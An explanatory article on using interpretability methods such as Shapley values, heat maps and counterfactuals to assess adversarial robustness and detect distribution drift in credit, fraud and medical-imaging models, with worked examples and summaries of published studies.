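# Using model interpretability to assess adversarial robustness and detect drift in automated decisions

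## Automated decisions, the ways they fail, and access to a model's internals

An automated decision system turns data about a person, a payment or an item into a decision with little or no human judgement. Banks use these systems to approve loans and block card payments, hospitals use them to sort scans, and online platforms use them to filter posts. Each system has a model, which converts the input into a number or a category, and a rule, which converts the model's output into an action. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) concentrates on the model, which it defines as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. The rule also matters, because the harm of a bad estimate comes from the decision that follows it.

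An automated decision system can do well in testing and still fail later for two reasons. Someone may tamper with an input to get the decision they want. Even without tampering, the applicants, payments or scans that arrive may gradually stop resembling the data the developers used to build the model. Interpretability research studies how a model arrives at its outputs, and its methods let an assessor look for either failure inside the model as well as in its record of right and wrong answers.

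A credit score small enough to check by hand makes most of the ideas concrete. Suppose a lender uses three features: income, credit utilisation (the share of their card limits that applicants have borrowed) and years at the current address. The lender standardises each feature, so that 0 is the average applicant and 1 is one standard deviation above the average, and the three features are statistically independent of one another. The score is

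f = 2·income − 3·utilisation + 1·years at address

and the lender approves when f is at least 0. An applicant with the values (0.5, 0.8, 0.4) earns a little more than average and has stayed a little longer at one address, but has borrowed well above the usual share of the limit. The score comes to 1.0 − 2.4 + 0.4 = −1.0, and the lender refuses. With a cut-off of −1 the same model would have led to an approval.

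### Manipulated inputs and threat models

An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make the model decide wrongly. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term evasion attack for making one after the model has gone into service. The attacker modifies a sample so that the prediction changes to one they chose, while keeping the sample close to the original by some measure of distance. For images, "close" usually means that a person would not notice the difference. For a loan application, it depends more on which false values would pass the lender's checks.

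Suppose the refused applicant moves part of a card balance, for a few days, to a lender that does not report to the credit bureau. Recorded utilisation falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the score rises to +0.2, and the lender approves. The applicant still owes the debt, so the input is adversarial. The lender cannot always detect an attack from the numbers alone. It would have received the same three numbers if the applicant had repaid that part of the debt, and in that case the approval might well have been right.

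For this reason an assessor begins with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and how much money or effort the changes would take. NIST classifies attacks on predictive models in a similar way. The attacker's goal may be to make the service unavailable, to make it produce wrong outputs (an integrity violation) or to extract private information. Capabilities include control over the training data, the model, the source code or the inputs at the time of use, and query access, which means submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. The attacker's knowledge can range from those outputs alone to the full workings of the system. An applicant who manipulates a credit file is attempting an integrity violation and controls some inputs at the time of use, usually with little knowledge of the model.

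That scheme has no separate category for how difficult or risky it is to change a feature, but this greatly affects what an attacker can do in practice. Moving a balance takes an afternoon, while forging a payslip risks prosecution and building a long address history honestly takes years. A claim that the credit score is robust means little unless it specifies which features an attacker can change and by how much.

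### Three ways the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data on which developers built a model and the data it now receives. To sort the possibilities, write X for the inputs, Y for the outcome and P(X,Y) for the probability of seeing them together. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper about models of student learning, factors this joint probability in two ways:

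P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)·P(X) = P(X|Y)·P(Y)

Here P(Y|X) is the probability of an outcome given the inputs, such as the chance that an applicant with a given income and utilisation will default. P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs given the outcome, such as the range of incomes among applicants who default or among those who repay. Each kind of shift is a change in one of the factors.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. A lender that opens a mobile app may attract younger applicants with short address histories who repay as often as earlier applicants with the same three values. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) gives the example of a model that detects COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. Developers train it on recordings from quiet hospital rooms, but the public uses it through telephone microphones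 with background noise.

Label shift, also known as prior probability shift, is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. The proportions of the classes change, but the distribution of features within each class does not. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on a medical study with equal numbers of healthy and infected people, which doctors then apply to the general population. P(Y|X) generally changes too, because by Bayes' rule a patient with a cough is more likely to be infected when a larger share of people are infected. Label shift is unusually simple to correct, since someone who knows the old and new proportions can adjust a well-calibrated model's probabilities without retraining it.

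In concept drift, the relation P(Y|X) changes. When interest rates rise, for example, borrowers default more often than last year's borrowers with the same income, utilisation and address history. Mougan Navarro describes a city-centre flat whose price drops during the pandemic although the flat has not changed. Definitions differ on whether the input distribution, P(X), must stay constant. The paper on student learning requires this, whereas Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, say only that P(X) may remain stable. The looser definition suits deployed systems better, because a recession changes both who applies for credit and how well they repay it.

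### Error rates and AUC

Any of these shifts can cause performance drift, a change over time in a deployed model's accuracy. But accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out right, can be misleading. For example, a fraud detector might flag 50% of fraudulent payments (its recall, or true positive rate) and 2% of genuine ones (its false positive rate). Its specificity is 100% minus the false positive rate, or 98%. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, the detector's accuracy is 97.5%, which is worse than the 99% it would reach by flagging nothing. If fraud rises to 10% of payments, accuracy drops to 93.2%, even though the detector's recall and false positive rate haven't changed.

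Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation*, monitor recall and specificity instead of the error rate. A change in class proportions alone, called label shift, can change the error rate and set off an alarm, but it does not change recall or specificity. On synthetic data and four real datasets, their detector raised no excess false alarms under label shift, unlike detectors that tracked the error rate.

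The false positive rate also affects how much work a detector creates for the staff who review its alerts. If 1% of a million payments are fraudulent, a detector that catches half of the fraud at a 2% false positive rate would flag 5,000 fraudulent payments and 19,800 legitimate ones, so about one alert in five would be fraud.

Both rates depend on where the operator sets the cut-off. AUC, short for area under the curve, summarises a classifier's performance across all cut-offs. It is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two fraudulent payments score 0.9 and 0.4, and three genuine ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a fraudulent payment with a genuine one, and the fraudulent payment scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about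 0.83. A cut-off of 0.45 would catch one of the two fraudulent payments and wrongly flag one of the three genuine ones. A classifier with a high AUC can therefore still have an unusable false positive rate at the cut-off an operator needs, particularly where fraud is rare.

Analysts can also use AUC in monitoring, by training a classifier to tell old data from new. An AUC near 0.5 means that the classifier found no difference. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) applies this test to explanations of a model's outputs instead of to the model's inputs.

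### Why nobody can simply watch the accuracy

Computing recall, specificity or AUC for a fraud detector or a credit score requires knowing which payments were fraudulent and which borrowers defaulted. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay in getting these outcome labels at 30 to 180 days for fraud, while disputes and chargebacks are resolved, and at 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. Reports of suspected money laundering may take years to resolve.

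In lending, the delay follows from the definition of default. *LendNova* (2026), a study of credit risk assessment with language models, counts a card account as bad if, within 18 months of opening, the lender writes off the debt or the borrower falls 90 days behind. The most widely used credit scores use a longer period, predicting a 90-day delinquency at any time in the next eight quarters, according to *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019). Under the 18-month definition, an account opened in January 2026 cannot count as good before July 2027, but it can count as bad much sooner. A default rate computed only from settled accounts would therefore start at 100% and fall once accounts could count as good, for reasons unrelated to the model.

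Some labels are never available, because the lender can't learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It collects outcomes only from people with a score of 0 or more, and Prati and de Faria point out that an evaluation based only on accepted cases can be biased. Mougan Navarro discusses a remedy: granting loans to a randomly selected group regardless of their scores. This would produce outcomes on both sides of the cut-off, but the lender would have to make loans that its own model predicts will fail, and borrowers who defaulted would face the consequences.

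*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period". Classic drift detectors cannot work during this period because they track a model's error rate, which requires labels. An operator can still compare current inputs and scores with those from development. This comparison detects covariate shift and, in part, label shift, but it misses concept drift when the inputs don't change.

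They also detect many changes that do not matter. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every statistical test for a change in the inputs was highly significant, but none of the changes was operationally meaningful. With enough data, almost any difference passes a significance test. The lender wants to know whether a change affects something its score depends on, such as applicants' utilisation, rather than something irrelevant to the score, such as the spelling of their street names. To tell which, it needs to know something about how the model uses its inputs.

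### Levels of access

How much of this an assessor can find out depends on the access the model's owner allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels. Black-box access lets an assessor submit inputs and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, and white-box access adds the rest of the model, including its parameters (the numbers fixed in training). Outside-the-box access means access to training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the first three levels as cumulative and the last as separate. The boundaries between levels are not sharp, and the labels are less informative than what an assessor can compute at each level. For example, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability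 Evaluations* (2026) places some internal activations in the grey-box level and full activations and gradients in the white-box level.

An assessor who sees only outputs can measure error rates on a test set, try manipulations by hand, search for damaging inputs by trial and error, or build an attack on a different model and see whether it also works on this one. If the credit system returns the score, the assessor can recover the whole formula with four queries. The average applicant (0, 0, 0) gets 0, and raising one feature at a time to 1 gives 2, −3 and 1. If the system returns only "approved" or "refused", the assessor has to search for the points where the answer flips, and can recover the weights only up to a common factor, since 4, −6 and 2 would produce the same decisions.

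Both procedures work because the assessor knows that the model is linear. Casper and colleagues stress that without such an assumption, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system. Querying can reveal failures, but finding none does not prove that the system has none.

A gradient is the list of slopes showing how fast the output changes as each input changes. For the credit score it is (2, −3, 1) everywhere. For a neural network it varies with the input, and an attacker can use it to find the most damaging small change. One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes at once. Someone with only query access would have to estimate them by changing each input slightly in turn, which takes more than 150,000 queries for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Casper and colleagues argue that many black-box attacks inefficiently estimate gradients that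 white-box access would provide directly.

Gradients do not help with decision trees. A tree's output is constant between splits and jumps at them, so its gradient is either zero or undefined. Ensembles of such trees are among the best-performing models on the tabular data that lenders and insurers use. For these models, useful internal access means access to the splits and the values at the leaves.

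Full access to a neural network also includes its parameters and its activations, the numerical outputs of the units inside the network for a given input. An assessor can train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input, to test whether the network has encoded a property such as an applicant's sex. Casper and colleagues argue that if no classifier can recover a property from the internal representations, this is stronger evidence that the model will not act on it than a series of test outputs that show no sign of its use. The argument is sound but limited, since a probe may fail only because the classifier is too weak.

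For detecting drift, access to the training data matters at least as much as access to the parameters. Someone who has every weight of the credit-scoring model but no sample of the original applicants has nothing to compare this month's applicants with.

Even the organisation that uses a model may not have full access to it. The Federal Reserve guidance acknowledges that banks may not receive the underlying code, data or methodology of a model they buy. Outside assessors of the most advanced AI systems often have only black-box access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* describes as dependent on the developer's discretion. One compromise, "de facto white-box" access, lets assessors run any computations they like on the owner's servers but not copy the parameters.

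Testing a system with gradients is useful even when its real attackers see only outputs, because they can build a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge and transfer the result. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on commercial language models arose this way. Also, if no permitted change to the inputs gets past the model when the attacker knows everything, none will when the attacker knows less, whereas resistance to a less informed attacker doesn't show that the model would resist a fully informed one.

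### Readable models and explanations computed afterwards

A person can have access to a model's parameters and still not understand the model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define interpretability as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. The credit score easily meets this definition, since anyone who sees its three coefficients can work out how an extra unit of utilisation will change the score. So does a small decision tree, because a reader can follow one branch from question to question. An additive model is somewhat more flexible. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, so the effect of income can level off at high incomes, and a reader can still inspect each curve.

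Models quickly become harder to read as they grow. A person can follow one decision tree with eight questions, but not the summed output of five hundred equally simple trees. For such ensembles, and for neural networks, assessors compute explanations after training. One popular method, LIME, generates many slightly altered copies of the case in question, collects the model's outputs for them and fits a simple model, often linear, to those outputs. The simple model's coefficients serve as the explanation.

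The credit score's explanation is the model itself. LIME instead fits a second, linear model, which can misdescribe the first. More generally, a feature attribution, which is a set of numbers for how much each input feature contributed to one output, depends on the analyst's choices. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes attributions should publish those assumptions too.

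### Shapley values

The most common attributions for tabular data are Shapley values, often called SHAP values after the software that estimates them. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team among its players. In a model the players are the features. Let N be the set of all p features, let T be some subset of them, and let v(T) be the model's average output when the features in T have the applicant's values and the others remain unknown. The contribution of feature j is

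$$\phi_j = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl(v(T \cup \{j\}) - v(T)\bigr)$$

The bracket on the right is the change in the average output when feature j becomes known after the features in T. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in T come before j. So the formula averages the change that each feature causes when the applicant's features are revealed one at a time, in every possible order.

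When nothing is known about the refused applicant, the average score is 0. Revealing utilisation first moves it to −2.4. If income is already known, the average is 1.0, and revealing utilisation moves it to −1.4, again a change of −2.4. The other orders give the same change, so utilisation contributes −2.4. By the same reasoning, income contributes +1.0 and years at address +0.4. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's contribution is always its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*).

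The three contributions sum to −1.0, which is the applicant's score minus the average score of 0. For every model and input, Shapley values add up to f(x) minus the average output, a property called efficiency. So if two applicants receive different scores from the same model, their attributions must differ in at least one feature.

The exact calculation needs v(T) for every subset T of the features. Three features have eight subsets, but thirty have more than a billion, so software samples the subsets or uses the structure of a particular kind of model. TreeSHAP uses the structure of tree ensembles, so it needs access to the trees.

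The phrase "remain unknown" in the definition of v(T) can be interpreted in two ways. In the interventional version, the analyst draws values for the unknown features independently of the known ones, while in the observational version, the analyst draws them from the values they tend to take given the known ones. The two versions give the same result for the lender's three features, which are independent, but can differ when features are correlated.

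Suppose the lender also records each applicant's recent credit enquiries, but the score does not use them. Enquiries are standardised too, and have a correlation of 0.5 with utilisation and none with the other features. The refused applicant has a value of 1 for enquiries. The interventional version gives enquiries a contribution of 0, because changing them never changes the score. In the observational version, assuming normally distributed features, learning the number of enquiries before utilisation raises the expected utilisation to 0.5 and lowers the expected score by 1.5. Learning it after utilisation does not change the expected score. Enquiries therefore get the average of the two, a contribution of −0.75, and the contribution of utilisation shrinks from −2.4 to −1.65. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in US health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model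 of five-year mortality without body mass index, and the observational version still gave body mass index a nonzero contribution.

Whether that is a fault depends on the question. Chen and colleagues trained a model of loan default on data from the lending platform LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by each version, and then set the features to their average values one at a time in rank order. The predicted risk fell much faster under the interventional ranking, because some features early in the observational ranking had little or no weight in the model. In a second experiment, they simulated the response to a drug from 40 genes out of 1,000 and tested which ranking better recovered the true 40. The observational version did better because it spread credit over correlated genes that the fitted model had left out. They call the interventional version "true to the model" and the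 observational one "true to the data".

The interventional version is the natural choice for questions of robustness, because an attacker manipulates the inputs of one particular model. But its independent draws produce combinations that no real applicant could have, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years at one address, and the model's output for them may be meaningless. Practice varies in drift monitoring. Mougan Navarro notes that some common software uses the interventional version by default, but he uses the observational version for tree models in his own work. An assessor who compares attributions from two dates has to use the same version for both, because a change of default in a software update could otherwise look like drift.

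## Checking before deployment which features the model relies on

Before a system goes into service, an assessor can use attributions to check whether the model reaches its outputs for acceptable reasons. Before examining the model, people who know the field list the features that the decision should rest on and those that should not matter. For the credit score, acceptable features include income, utilisation and years at address, but not the brand of phone the applicant used to fill in the form.

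The assessor then computes attributions for a large sample of cases. The average absolute Shapley value of each feature gives a global attribution, which ranks features by their overall effect on the model's score. If the lender's three features follow normal distributions, applicants lie on average about 0.8 standard deviations from the mean on each, so the global attributions are 2.4 for utilisation, 1.6 for income and 0.8 for years at address. These averages can hide rare effects, since a feature that moves the score by 10 points for one applicant in a thousand averages only 0.01. The assessor therefore also reads local attributions for single cases, especially those where the model was confident but wrong.

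A high attribution for a feature that should not matter suggests but does not prove that the model relies on it. To test this, the assessor alters or removes the feature and checks whether the output changes, then runs the model on data from another site or a later period.

The main thing to look for is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but not where the lender will use the model. Suppose the lender merges its own records of borrowers who repaid with a debt collector's file of borrowers who defaulted, and the collector never recorded e-mail addresses. A flexible model can then separate the two groups almost perfectly by checking whether the e-mail field is empty, and it will do equally well on held-out cases from the same files. Once the system is live, nearly every applicant gives an address, so the model approves nearly everyone. The shortcut is a drift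 risk because its link to default came from how the training data were gathered and disappears when the data come from elsewhere. Applicants can also exploit it, since someone who is refused after leaving the field blank can enter any address and try again. Faking an income is much harder.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined neural networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Researchers had trained several published systems on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources, medical or not, coincided perfectly with the diagnosis.

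DeGrave and colleagues built a dataset of this type. The negatives came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients at a single US hospital. The positives came from a collection of 408 images of 262 patients, gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Their second dataset looked safer because its positives and negatives both came from the Valencia region of Spain. However, the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, over a different period.

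The networks trained on the US and web images did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on images from their own source and poorly on the others.

DeGrave and colleagues checked several other possible causes of the drop. Simpler models showed the same gap, so the network's size did not explain it. The labels might also have differed in meaning, since images in published papers tend to show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look clear. But the gap persisted when the researchers counted as positive only the Spanish X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

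To find out what the networks used, they computed heat maps, which are feature attributions drawn over the image, with a method called Expected Gradients. It needs access to the network's gradients. The attribution of pixel i in image x is

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here x′ is a randomly drawn reference image, in this case a COVID-negative one from the training data, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The method blends the reference image into the image of interest in a proportion set by α, measures the slope of the output with respect to the pixel at that blend, and multiplies the slope by the difference between the pixel's values in the two original images. It then averages the results over many draws of x′ and α. In the credit score the slopes are constant, so the formula gives the same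 numbers as the Shapley values.

The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should. They also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows that authors had drawn on published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use any of these to look for COVID-19.

For further evidence, the researchers trained a pair of generative networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and back. The networks changed the density of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders. The original classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, so the changes included most of the features the classifiers relied on.

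The researchers then tested this directly by swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the positive image by about 280 and multiplied those in the negative image by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the odds as much in the positive image, and only four raised them as much in the negative one. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These effect sizes come from single examples, but the comparison with random patches makes it unlikely that the cutting and pasting itself caused the changes.

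The external test had exposed a problem, but it could not show how much of the remaining performance depended on shortcuts, because some shortcuts work at both sites. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, on images from new hospitals too. If men made up more of the positive cases in both datasets, a model could gain accuracy at both by detecting sex. The patient's position in the frame also differed between positives and negatives in a similar way in both datasets. A model that relied only on such shortcuts could pass an external test and fail at a third hospital.

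### When the assessor does not know what to look for

An earlier study had found that a pneumonia model used text on X-rays, so there was reason to suspect the side markers. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) investigated whether explanations help an assessor who has no such clue.

The researchers planted shortcuts in three image tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, assessing knee X-rays, and telling dog breeds apart. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and it appeared only in images of one class. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the shortcut's class. They counted a model as dependent on the shortcut if its predictions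 switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if they switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues scored the similarity of heat maps on a scale where unrelated images get close to 0 and identical ones get 1. In the bone-age task, they gave images with the tag to models that relied on it and compared the heat maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag. Four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so heat maps can support a suspicion that the assessor already has. But the same comparison gave scores between 0.46 and 0.61 for normal models, which did not use the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for normal models in the dog task, so an assessor who trusted these maps would suspect a sound model. The methods performed poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew what to look for.

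An assessor who does not suspect a problem may have only images without the tag, and on these the heat maps did not reveal which models relied on it. The heat maps of those models did differ from those of normal models, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods in the bone-age task. This difference is little help to an assessor who has no normal model for comparison, and it does not identify the tag as the cause, since the tag is not in the images.

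The same researchers asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model. Some saw heat maps, and some saw the training images that most influenced the prediction. Others saw concept scores, which measure how the output responds to a named concept such as "striped pattern" in the network's activations. A control group saw only predictions.

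The control group gave a model that relied on a shortcut a median rating of 4. Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, each of the three explanations lowered the median to 3, the middle of the scale, so they were less confident in the model but did not reject it. Those in this group who saw influential training images also gave a normal model a median of 3, so their doubt did not separate bad models from good ones. Among people who had been warned, only those who saw concept scores gave a median as low as 2, and a concept score requires the assessor to name the concept first.

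Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) showed in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that heat maps of random noise scored at least 0.96 on all three similarity measures used by Adebayo and colleagues, almost the same as heat maps designed to be perfect. They proposed measuring how much information an explanation carries instead. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 image classifiers that depended on it and 100 that did not, and computed explanations for all of them. They then trained another classifier to predict from a single explanation whether the model depended on the shortcut, and tested it on models not used in its training. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the explanation carried no usable information.

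Heat maps gave accuracies of 72% to 83% on drawings of simple flat shapes and 99% to 100% on images of three-dimensional shapes. For the three-dimensional shapes, accuracy stayed above 98% even on images that neither contained the shortcut nor belonged to its class, although a person looking at those heat maps sees nothing unusual.

The result is evidence against the claim that the explanations contain no information. But an assessor could not use the method to find an unknown shortcut, because Cardozo and colleagues trained their detector on models with the same shortcut it later had to recognise. To train such a detector, somebody must already know the shortcut well enough to plant it in a hundred models. The images were also much simpler than X-rays.

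### Visible features and informative features

More recent work may explain the false suspicions in the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In one version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, which made the watermark a shortcut. In another, it appeared on half of the pictures of each animal, so it carried no information about which animal was shown. The third version had no watermarks.

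The network trained with the shortcut had an AUC of 0.92 on pictures similar to its training pictures, but only 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs. The network trained on the balanced pictures scored 0.89 on both tests. The two networks had therefore learned different things, and a useful attribution method should show a difference between them.

The five methods barely showed whether the watermark had been informative in training. On pictures with a watermark, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance, whichever version of the training data the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance. In the comparison between the shortcut and balanced versions, whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection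 filter, which does not use the network, gave similar importance maps. Reversing the numerical code for brightness, so that dark pixels had high values, left the images visually unchanged but reversed the watermark's effect on the attributions for some methods.

Clark and colleagues tested only one type of network, on images, with each method's default settings. Within those limits, their result suggests that a bright patch on a heat map is weak evidence of a shortcut. The side markers on X-rays are bright letters on a dark background, so they might have stood out in the heat maps even if the network ignored them. The main evidence against the COVID-19 networks is therefore the test that swapped the markers, because it measured changes in the prediction rather than in the heat map.

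An attribution can correctly show that a network relies on a feature but mislead the assessor about why. Clark and colleagues point out that a network may detect a watermark in order to discount it when identifying the animal underneath. The network then relies on the watermark without treating it as a sign of a dog, and removing this ability could make the network worse. To tell this use from a shortcut, the assessor has to break the link between watermark and class in the test data and see whether performance falls.

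### Searching many cases at once

Patterns across thousands of heat maps might be informative even if a single heat map is unreliable. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) computes attributions for a whole dataset and groups similar ones into clusters, which a person then inspects. For example, in a set of handwritten digits where half of the zeros are red, one cluster contains zeros that the network recognises by colour and another contains those it recognises by shape.

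*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tests SpRAy on nine variants of five image datasets. Eight of the variants had only 1,000 images for training and validation, with a strong link between the shortcut and the class. In one of these, the colour of tissue samples depended on the hospital they came from, and the hospital almost always indicated whether cancer was present. The network reached 99% accuracy on validation data with the same link, but 55% on test data without it, barely better than guessing.

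SpRAy did not produce usable labels for four of the nine variants. Some of the others required extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have repeated that tuning. These conditions were deliberately hard, with as few as eight training images in which the shortcut pointed to the wrong class, but small medical datasets can be just as unbalanced.

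Heat maps also have limitations that clustering them cannot fix. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that heat maps can miss a model's sensitivity to an object's size, position or colour profile, and cannot highlight a feature that is absent. They instead generate counterfactuals, which are small, realistic alterations of an image that change the model's decision. Delzer and Bender show one for a network meant to recognise smiles, in which the mouth is unchanged but a watermark in the corner is more opaque. Someone with no training in machine learning can see that the watermark should not change the network's answer from frown to smile.

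The same images can help to correct the model. An expert correctly labels each misleading counterfactual, and the developer adds it to the training data. In Delzer and Bender's comparison of five correction methods, this method had the highest average accuracy across combinations of class and shortcut on six of the nine variants. It raised the average from 51% to 95% on synthetic pictures of squares, but brought no improvement on one of the tissue datasets. Both researchers had helped to develop the method, and a second network trained on unbiased data replaced the human expert, so an independent trial with real experts might give less favourable results.

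### Simulating plausible changes

Swapping a marker between X-rays is easy because it leaves the rest of the image intact. In tabular data, changing one feature alone can create impossible cases, like the 20-year-old with thirty years at one address. Lafrance and colleagues avoid this by changing a relation between features and outcome in a simulated population. First, an algorithm infers from the data which variables influence which others. The researchers then fit an equation for each variable, with a coefficient β for each of its causes, and check that the simulated data resemble the real data and that the classifier performs about equally well on both. To simulate concept drift, they multiply a chosen coefficient by 1 + δ, so a δ of −0.35 makes the relation 35% weaker. They then generate new people and test the unchanged classifier on them.

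The researchers applied this to a survey of mental health in technology companies and a classifier that predicts whether a respondent has sought treatment. In their scenario, people still report that their mental health interferes with their work, but more of them decide to manage without professional help. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, started at about 0.78 and fell below the researchers' limit of 0.7 once the link between interference and seeking treatment had weakened by about 35%. That figure is a rough margin of safety, since 95% of the estimates from 50 repeated simulations lay between 21% and 44%. Three other versions of the causal structure, one deliberately implausible, gave estimates between 30% and 40%.

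The simulation can also be used to check attributions. Lafrance and colleagues ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value and weakened the relations behind the top five in turn. Precision fell below the limit only when they weakened the relation behind work interference, the top feature. The other four relations could lose half their strength without precision falling that far. The researchers conclude that a high attribution does not imply fragility. Their results support SHAP more than this conclusion suggests, since work interference had an average of 2.06 and the next feature only 0.34. The ranking correctly identified the feature to worry about, but the lender or hospital could not use it to determine how much change the model would tolerate.

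A cruder test shuffles a feature's values among people at random. Shuffling all the answers about work interference cut precision to 0.55, compared with 0.69 when the simulation halved the strength of the relation. Shuffling also broke the links between interference and every other answer, so part of the drop came from combinations of answers that would rarely occur in reality. But the simulation assumes that no unmeasured factor influences several of the variables at once and that the equations are essentially linear, and it can test only scenarios that someone has thought of.

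### When the model itself is readable

Much of this work becomes unnecessary if the assessor can see directly how the model uses each feature. This requires features that mean something on their own, such as income and utilisation, and not just a simple formula. DeGrave and colleagues tried a logistic regression, among other models, on the X-rays. It had one coefficient per input, but its inputs were 1,024 features computed by a neural network, so it was no easier to interpret than the network. Its performance also fell just as much on new data.

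*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network gave the most accurate predictions, but a set of readable rules learned from the same data included one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A system that used the rule to send them home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk. The project's researchers decided against using the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern, or others like it, and nobody could inspect it to find out.

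Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with some pairwise terms on the pneumonia data. The asthma effect appeared as a separate term, which a doctor could inspect and a developer could remove or correct without retraining everything else. They could see the term in the model, but needed medical knowledge to recognise that it was dangerous.

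## Measuring how far an attacker can move a decision

How far an attacker would have to change a feature to reverse a decision depends on the threat model and on how close each case lies to the cut-off. An assessor cannot work this out just from knowing that the model relies on the feature, but one who can see the model's parameters, or the splits and leaf values of its trees, can often calculate it exactly.

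### What an attacker can change, and at what cost

Some features are harder to manipulate than others, and the difficulty can also depend on the direction of the change. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a malware author, who can remove a digital signature from a program more easily than add one from Microsoft. Similarly, a credit applicant can raise their utilisation in an afternoon by spending, but needs money or credit from another lender to lower it.

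Chen and colleagues rated the cost to an attacker of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. They used the ratings to set a range around each feature's true value, with wider ranges for changes that cost less. They then trained tree models to withstand any change within these ranges and tested them on spam links posted to Twitter. Evading their best model cost 10.6 times as much as evading an ordinarily trained one. Wider ranges generally lowered accuracy and raised the false positive rate, and did not always make the model more robust, so assuming a more powerful attacker is not necessarily safer.

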